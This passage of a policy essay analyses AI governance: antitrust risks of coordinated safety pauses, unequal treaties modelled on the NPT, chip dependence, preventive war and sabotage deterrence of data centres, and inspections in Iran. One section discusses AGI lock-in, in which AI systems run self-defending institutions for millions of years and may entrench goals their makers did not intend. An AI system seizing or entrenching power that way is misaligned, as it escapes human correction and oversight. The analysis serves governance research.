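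Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the smaller Canadian company Cohere, objected to rules written by "a small group of commercially aligned companies". *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption a ruse. China has a similar complaint about American companies, since Amodei's essay also proposed slowing Chinese progress. The state newspaper China Daily compared the plan to a club that writes its membership rules before announcing the guest list (quoted in Tom's Hardware, *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*).

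A newcomer can break up a cartel. Idowu and colleagues describe how three French mobile phone companies avoided offering cheap options until a fourth entered the market in 2012. The three then launched low-cost brands of their own. But a newcomer could also undermine a genuine safety pause. If it ignored the pause and overtook the companies that were keeping to it, those companies might give up the pause too. Even companies that sincerely want a pause therefore have a reason to keep newcomers out, so outsiders would find it hard to judge their motives.

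### Remedies

Companies could make a safety agreement easier to judge by publishing its terms, the reasons for them and an end date. They shouldn't publish everything about each company's behaviour, because that can help a cartel, as the Danish prices show. An independent monitor could instead receive the training records and tell the companies only whether everyone had complied. Idowu and colleagues describe a similar role in construction, where outside observers attend contract meetings to prevent side deals. A competition official could attend AI companies' safety talks for the same purpose.

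Companies could also notify regulators before an agreement takes effect. In America they can already ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it currently intends to challenge a plan. Most respondents to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's survey opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance or letters of this kind. The Chamber, a business lobby, chose the respondents, so their answers don't show what competition lawyers in general think.

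A letter or guidance doesn't stop customers from suing, so AI companies may want more protection. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that by October they had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. Congress could protect them from lawsuits, but one survey respondent warned that a law would be harder to correct than guidance if the technology changed. A short-term exemption that covered only agreements the government had reviewed would limit this problem.

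Criminals and plotters won't notify anyone, so governments also need informers. Many competition authorities offer immunity to the first cartel member that confesses. In a European case against truck manufacturers, MAN revealed the cartel and avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion, while the others paid €2.93 billion in total.

Commitment devices could weaken a cartel member's incentive to confess. Suppose the cartel's future is worth 40 to a member and the fine for being caught is 100. If someone else will expose the cartel with probability *p*, staying silent is worth 40(1 − *p*) − 100*p* and confessing first is worth 0, so the member does better to confess once *p* is above 29%. Suppose instead that each member has left a deposit of 60 with a program that confiscates it from anyone who confesses. Confessing then costs 60, and the member does better to stay silent until *p* reaches 71%.

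A government could refund an informer's lost deposit, or hide the informer's identity so that the other members wouldn't know whose deposit to take. A company's identity is hard to hide once it has received immunity, but an employee can stay anonymous for longer. The European Commission already runs an encrypted channel for reporting cartels anonymously.

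## How the tools can entrench or destabilise a balance of power

States can use safety rules to hold rivals back, much as companies can use them to keep newcomers out. A state that writes the rules, employs the inspectors and makes the chips can protect its lead over states that do none of this. The same tools can also upset a balance of power, because a state may learn from an inspection that its rival is about to overtake it, and where to strike before that happens.

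### The bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 1970, treats its members unequally. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China may keep their weapons because they had exploded a nuclear device before 1967. Every other member promises never to acquire nuclear weapons and opens its nuclear material to inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The five recognised nuclear states admit inspectors only to the civilian sites they choose to offer.

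| Who made the promise | What they promised | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| States without nuclear weapons | Never to acquire them, and to accept inspections | Nearly all complied, but North Korea left and built weapons |
| States with nuclear technology | To share it for civilian use | Many countries received help, though critics fear that some of it spread knowledge useful for weapons |
| The five nuclear states | To negotiate in good faith towards disarmament | The world's stockpile fell from about 70,000 warheads in the 1980s to about 12,000, but all five still have nuclear weapons |

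About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons but only nine have, according to Stafford and Trager's preliminary paper *The IAEA Solution* (2022). They think the offer of civilian technology helped persuade countries such as Egypt and Ukraine to go without, along with other factors such as protection by nuclear-armed allies. A world with nine nuclear states is probably safer than one with 40, even for the countries that gave up the option.

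But the states without weapons have little power to change the terms. An amendment needs the consent of all five nuclear states. The treaty originally ran for 25 years, so the other members could have made its renewal depend on disarmament, but in 1995 they agreed to extend it indefinitely. India never joined, because it considered the treaty discriminatory, and it tested nuclear devices in 1974 and 1998. In 2008 the main exporters of nuclear technology exempted India from their usual restrictions, so it could buy civilian technology while keeping its weapons, a better deal than the treaty offers to members that kept their promise not to acquire any.

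### An unequal agreement on AI

Suppose A and B sign a similar treaty with other states, including a smaller one, C. The treaty allows only A and B to train models with more than 10^26 operations. As training becomes more efficient, A and B would want to lower C's limit. If efficiency triples each year, the rate used earlier, they would want to lower it to about 3.7 × 10^24 operations within three years. C would then lose the right to do work that was legal when it signed.

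Even a rule that treats everyone alike can preserve a lead. Suppose A has a million chips, C has 50,000, and both add the maximum of 10% a year that the rule allows. After ten years, A will still have 20 times as many chips as C, and the gap will have grown from 950,000 chips to about 2.5 million.

A and B would probably also supply most of the inspectors, since few people elsewhere would have worked on the largest training runs. Their citizens would then read C's records and judge whether C had complied, and C would have few experts of its own to contest a finding.

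C might still accept if it got enough in return. Stafford and Trager model a race in which the leader shares some discoveries and the laggard agrees not to pursue the most dangerous technology. Cash payments work less well. The laggard foresees that the leader would stop making regular payments once the laggard was too far behind to race. If the leader paid everything at the start, the laggard could take the money and race anyway. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race if the leader breaks the deal, so the leader has a continuing reason to keep it.

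Stafford and Trager find that when the rewards for winning are high, this bargain works only if the gap between leader and laggard is neither too large nor too small. If the laggard is far behind, it cannot threaten to catch up, so the leader has no need to share. A laggard that is almost level has too good a chance of winning to give up. The bargain might therefore suit A and B at some stage of their race but would offer C little.

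### Countries that make the chips

A state that buys all its AI chips depends on the seller even if the chips contain no off-switch. Suppose C buys all its chips from A, the chips last five years, and C replaces a fifth of them each year. If A stops selling, C will have lost 40% of its computing power after two years, and its remaining chips will be out of date.

This dependence could affect the whole economy. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect a country's economic power to depend on how many AI chips it has, because chips could run AI systems that do people's work. They also want governments to treat advanced chips like enriched uranium, with licences for sales, checks on buyers and functions that disable smuggled chips. This is meant to keep them from terrorists and "small pariah states". Whoever grants the licences would decide which states count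 as pariahs, and a supplier could be tempted to include a state that was merely inconvenient to it.

Chip-making states would also find it easier to leave an agreement. Aarne and Petrie note that under the flexHEG plan, in which chips enforce shared rules, a state with its own chip industry could gradually withdraw by making chips without the controls, which a state that only buys chips could not do. They point out that in 2025 no state had a complete supply chain for the best chips, and suggest that countries could deliberately keep the supply chain divided. Each supplier would then depend on the others, but buyers outside the group would still depend on all of them.

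### Institutions that could last for millions of years

Unequal treaties have usually weakened in the end because governments fell, leaders died or new powers arose. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and lock-in*, argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all the mental work people can, could remove these limits. Their argument has roughly four steps:

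1. Digital systems could preserve a detailed description of almost any set of values or goals without losing information. The description could include AI systems that answer questions about what its founders wanted.
2. AGI systems could run an institution that pursues those goals competently. They don't grow old, and the institution could replace any that changed with a copy of the original.
3. If the institution was powerful enough to begin with, it could defend itself against rebels and outside rivals.
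4. It could therefore keep pursuing the same goals for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

The first step is the strongest. Suppose an institution keeps nine copies of its charter, each with a 1% chance of damage in any year, and repairs damaged copies at the end of each year by comparing them with the others. If the damage is independent, most of the copies will be damaged in the same year only about once in 80 million years. A hidden fault shared by all nine copies would invalidate this calculation, so the institution would have to use different kinds of storage.

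Preserving a text is easier than applying it to things the founders never imagined. Consulting copies of the original AI systems may help, but two faithful copies could still disagree about a new question. The second step also assumes that people can build AGI systems that reliably do what their makers intend, which nobody yet knows how to guarantee. If the systems don't do what the founders intend, the founders would lose control, but the systems' own goals might be locked in instead.

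Rivalry makes the third step doubtful. If several powers have AGI, each can challenge the others, and the argument then requires most of them to agree on an institution or one to defeat the rest. Holden Karnofsky, whose essays on the future of AI relied on lock-in, admitted in the Cold Takes post *Weak point in “most important century”: lock-in* that his treatment was "pretty hand-wavy" and had no in-depth technical report behind it. Finnveden and colleagues later supplied a fuller argument, but it shows at most that such lock-in would be technically feasible, and how likely it is depends on politics.

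Verification tools matter most to the third step. A group of states that tracked every large collection of chips, and could block some of them from running, would be well placed to stop any challenger from building a rival AGI. They might set up this system to prevent a catastrophe and keep it after the danger had passed, because it also protected their position.

### Why news of a coming shift can start a war

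Verification can also make a conflict more likely by revealing that one state will soon be much stronger. In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon explained why a state in decline might attack even though both sides would prefer a peaceful deal.

Suppose two states, A and B, dispute something worth 100, of which 10 comes this year and 90 in later years. A war would destroy a fifth of the total. If B would win a war today with probability *p* = 0.6, it can expect 0.6 × 80 = 48 from fighting now. If the balance of power stayed the same, they could divide everything in proportion to their strength and B would get 60, so it would prefer peace.

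But suppose A will have a powerful new AI system next year, which will cut B's chance of winning a later war to *p′* = 0.3. A could then insist on a new division that gave B only 27 of the remaining 90. Even if A handed over everything this year to keep the peace, B would end up with 37, so it does better to attack now and expect 48. In general, B attacks if

80*p* > 10 + 90*p′*

When *p* is 0.6, B attacks if it expects *p′* to fall below about 0.42, but accepts a smaller fall.

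A would gladly promise B 50 to avoid a war that would leave A with only 32. But nothing would make A keep this promise once it was stronger. Robert Powell showed in 2006 that several apparently different explanations of war depend on this problem, a large and rapid shift in power that one side cannot credibly promise not to exploit.

Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro added in 2014 that such shifts usually result from a decision, such as starting a nuclear programme. If B can see A's decision in time and would attack because of it, A has a reason not to start. The danger comes when B is unsure. If A is secretly building the system and makes no special concession, B will get 6 this year and 27 later, or 33 in total. If A is not building it, B will get 60. Let *q* be the probability that A is building it. B prefers to attack when

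33*q* + 60(1 − *q*) < 48

which is true when *q* is above about 0.44. Suppose B's estimate is 60%. A reliable inspection that finds nothing would prevent a mistaken war. But if B's estimate is 30% and inspectors find the system nearly finished, their accurate report starts a war that ignorance would have delayed. Verification is therefore much safer if it begins before A has the new system within reach, when A can still stop and B can see that it has.

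Leaders have considered such attacks. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It attacked neither country, and both developed nuclear weapons. This restraint fits the model if leaders expected a war to be very destructive. If a war destroyed half of what A and B were disputing, B could expect only 30 from attacking and would accept the 37.

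### Declared data centres as targets

To check A's computing, B needs to know where A's data centres are, how much power they draw and what work they do. An attacker needs the same information. Satellites can already find A's biggest sites, so declarations add more information about small or buried ones, and about which large site is doing the important work.

Suppose A has 40 large data centres and trains its most advanced model at one of them. If B doesn't know which, it has to attack all 40 to be sure of stopping the training. If B could identify the site from records shared under an agreement, it could attack only that one. An attack would then be easier and so more tempting, but it would also spare the 39 sites that run ordinary services.

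States have sometimes accepted this risk. In 1988, India and Pakistan agreed not to attack each other's nuclear installations, and they have exchanged lists of these sites every January since 1992. The lists would help an attacker, but without them neither side would know exactly which sites the agreement covered. A and B could add a similar promise to their AI agreement, though the promise would be weakest when one of them feared it was about to fall far behind.

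### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues make the vulnerability of data centres part of a strategy they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction. If any state tried to gain dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, and the expectation of sabotage would deter states from trying. Rivals could start by spying, then secretly corrupt a training run, attack cooling or power systems through the internet, and bomb the data centre if all else failed.

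The proposal relies on sabotage being much less destructive than war, so a cyberattack might be worthwhile in response to a smaller shift in power than the one in the example. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that projects cannot easily escape the threat of sabotage. Building a data centre deep underground could take three to five times as long and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and spies or hackers could still get in.

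*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* makes the condition for stability explicit: *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) requires each side to have enough knowledge of the other's projects and enough ability to sabotage them. Suppose a project costs 100 and is worth 300 if it succeeds. Rivals notice it with probability *v* and can stop a project they have noticed with probability *k*. The state goes ahead if

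300(1 − *vk*) > 100

so *vk* must be at least two-thirds to deter it. If *v* is 0.9 and *k* is 0.8, their product is 0.72 and the state holds back. If it hides its work better and *v* falls to 0.6, the product is 0.48 and it goes ahead. Should A be able to stop B's projects but not the reverse, the arrangement would protect A's lead instead of deterring both.

Inspections raise *v*, and Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that states could use the threat of sabotage to demand them. They propose AI inspectors that would report only whether a site was building a dangerous new model. This would make rivals less likely to attack a data centre serving ordinary customers. They also recommend that states agree on the steps of escalation and build large data centres away from cities.

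Better computer security would lower *k*. According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), if projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, the strategy would rest entirely on the threat of missile strikes, which would be dangerously unstable. Companies and governments have good reasons to improve security, including keeping models away from terrorists, so the milder forms of deterrence may weaken over time.

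False alarms are another danger, because rivals may act on them. At the error rates used earlier, most of the sites that rivals sabotaged after an alarm would be compliant, and their owners would have a strong reason to retaliate, hide their work or refuse further inspections.

### Iran and the inspectors

An attack on declared sites can leave inspectors unable to check them, as happened in Iran. On 12 June 2025, Iran told the IAEA about a new uranium enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors were due to visit on 13 June, but Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) reports that Israel's attack that day prevented the visit. On 22 June, the United States bombed the nuclear plants at Natanz, Isfahan and Fordow.

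Iran then suspended cooperation with the IAEA and accused it of aiding the attacks. The agency's head, Rafael Grossi, rejected this and said nobody could believe that an IAEA report would trigger military action (Massoud, 2025, *UN nuclear chief says inspectors working in Iran but barred*). If Iran's leaders believe that inspectors help their enemies choose targets, they have a reason to keep inspectors out, even if the belief is false and Iran is not building a bomb.

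In September 2025 Iran and the IAEA signed an agreement in Cairo on resuming inspections, but as of late October they had not carried it out. Iran later said the bombed sites were too unsafe to enter. Grossi, the IAEA's head, replied that Iran would have to admit inspectors to confirm this (Kurdistan24's *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Nuclear Site Access*). The Pentagon claimed to have completely destroyed the facilities, while Iran's ambassador to Russia called the damage "insignificant". Without inspections, outsiders could not check on site which account was right.

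A new war began on 28 February 2026, and attacks again hit nuclear facilities. In June, Grossi said that Iran was still deciding which sites his inspectors could visit, according to Iran International's *US blocks Iraqi oil tankers over alleged Iran tolls*. The inspectors visited the Bushehr power plant in September. That month the IAEA's board referred Iran to the United Nations Security Council for not complying with its obligations, the first such referral in 20 years, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

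By November 2026, the agency could not rule out that Iran had diverted nuclear material. It had estimated that on 13 June 2025 Iran held 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, close to the 90% needed for a bomb. It no longer knew how much there was or where it was, and it didn't know the exact location of the new Isfahan plant. As Libnanews stresses, failing to verify that material is still in civilian use doesn't prove that someone has diverted it.

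Grossi offered some reassurance in October, when he said he saw no sign of Iran trying to repair or rebuild the damaged facilities, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين*. But an Iranian deputy foreign minister said in November that inspectors could not enter the damaged sites until the war had ended permanently and Iran's conditions had been met.

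Shutting out inspectors is weak evidence of guilt if an innocent state would do the same, as in Iraq, and an attack makes an innocent state more likely to do it. Suppose outsiders think there is a 20% chance that a state is building a bomb, and that 90% of states building one would end inspections. In peacetime, perhaps 5% of innocent states would also end them, so ending inspections raises the probability of guilt to about 82%. After an attack, perhaps 70% of innocent states would end them, so the probability rises only to about 24%. In the earlier example, B attacks when its estimate is above 44%, so a rival with that threshold could start a second war by mistake if it judged a bombed state by the peacetime figures.

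A and B could prepare for this by agreeing on when either may suspend access, for how long, and what monitoring would continue in the meantime. Sealed power meters might keep recording even if inspectors had to leave. Such an agreement would leave less uncertainty than the IAEA faced in Iran, though it would not satisfy a state that believed the meters helped its enemy find targets.

### Timing and revision

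An agreement can also become dangerous if one side opens up first. Suppose A admits inspectors to its data centres in January and B does so in July. For six months, B can plan an attack with much better information than A has. The two could instead start on the same day, or open one site each at a time, so that neither ever reveals much more than the other.

The same problem arises when chips enforce the rules. Aarne and Petrie warn that a state could delay installing stricter rules until others had done so, so that for a while only its chips could break them. If both sides' chips confirmed they were ready before the new rules took effect anywhere, neither would have to go first.

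Fixed terms become harder to defend as power shifts. If state C grows as strong as state A but still has the limits set for a small state, it can gain equal terms only by persuading A or leaving the agreement. Terms that are easy to revise are also risky, because state B can't rely on a limit that A can renegotiate once it is stronger.

Aarne and Petrie describe a compromise in which the rules can be loosened but never tightened. After a serious AI accident, for example, states might ban all large computations on new chips and then allow particular kinds as they learned which were safe. Chip owners would know that no later update could ban a computation already permitted. But the first rules would have to be strict enough to cover dangers nobody had yet discovered, and efficiency gains could eventually make permitted computations dangerous.

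### A balance that both sides can verify

If tools could stop A from exploiting its new strength, B would have no reason to attack. Aarne and Petrie describe two kinds of guarantee that might do this. A balance-of-power guarantee would keep any major state from getting too far ahead. A sovereignty guarantee would let the leading state advance but assure others that this state would not use its lead to threaten their survival.

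States could keep a balance by several means, each with a different weakness:

| Method | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Limit the compute, data or size of models | Better algorithms still let one side pull ahead |
| Limit each side's total number of chips | The side with better algorithms still gets more from each chip |
| Limit what models can do | Tests would have to resist deliberate cheating |
| Share access to the best models | The leader gives up much of the benefit of its work |
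| Let each side stop the other's training | Either side could use its veto to extract concessions |
| Develop advanced AI only in a joint project | Rivals would have to agree to govern it together |

Aarne and Petrie compare the mutual veto to a less destructive version of deterrence by sabotage, since one state could slow another down without hacking or bombing it. They expect states to use the veto mainly as leverage to make the leader slow down or share its technology.

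A sovereignty guarantee requires less of the leader. State A could promise not to build missile defences that would make state B's nuclear weapons useless, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in a 1972 treaty. But AI might produce threats that nobody had thought to ban, and by then B would be too far behind to do much about them. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect lagging states to press for a balance of power while they still have military and economic power, and leading states to offer sovereignty guarantees instead.

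They also use a simple model to test whether A and B would keep an agreement. Continued cooperation is worth 1 to each state and winning a race is worth *W*, while losing or a catastrophe is worth 0. If a race would end in catastrophe with probability *r*, and the first state to break the agreement would otherwise win with probability *h*, neither gains by breaking it as long as

*W*(1 − *r*)*h* < 1

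With *W* = 1.5 and *r* = 0.1, the agreement is stable if *h* is below 0.74. Fast detection keeps *h* low because the other side can resume racing before the cheater gains much of a lead. Aarne and Petrie therefore think an agreement that relies on verification would probably be more stable than one enforced by the chips. Under chip enforcement, a state whose rival had bypassed the controls might need a long time to remove them from its own chips.

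These results depend heavily on what the states value. If winning is worth 2, *h* has to stay below 0.56. The model also treats losing the race as no better than a catastrophe. If losing were worth 0.5 instead, the limit in the first example would fall from 0.74 to 0.61, because a state would have less to fear from a race. The model doesn't include preventive attack, so it cannot show whether a state would fight after discovering that the other had cheated.

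The model also leaves out C. An agreement that preserved the balance between A and B could keep either from dominating the other but still leave C permanently behind. Aarne and Petrie suggest that smaller states could act as a bloc that would have to sign every change to the rules. This would give C some protection against a deal between A and B at its expense, but it would also make it harder for A and B to update the rules quickly when a new danger appeared.
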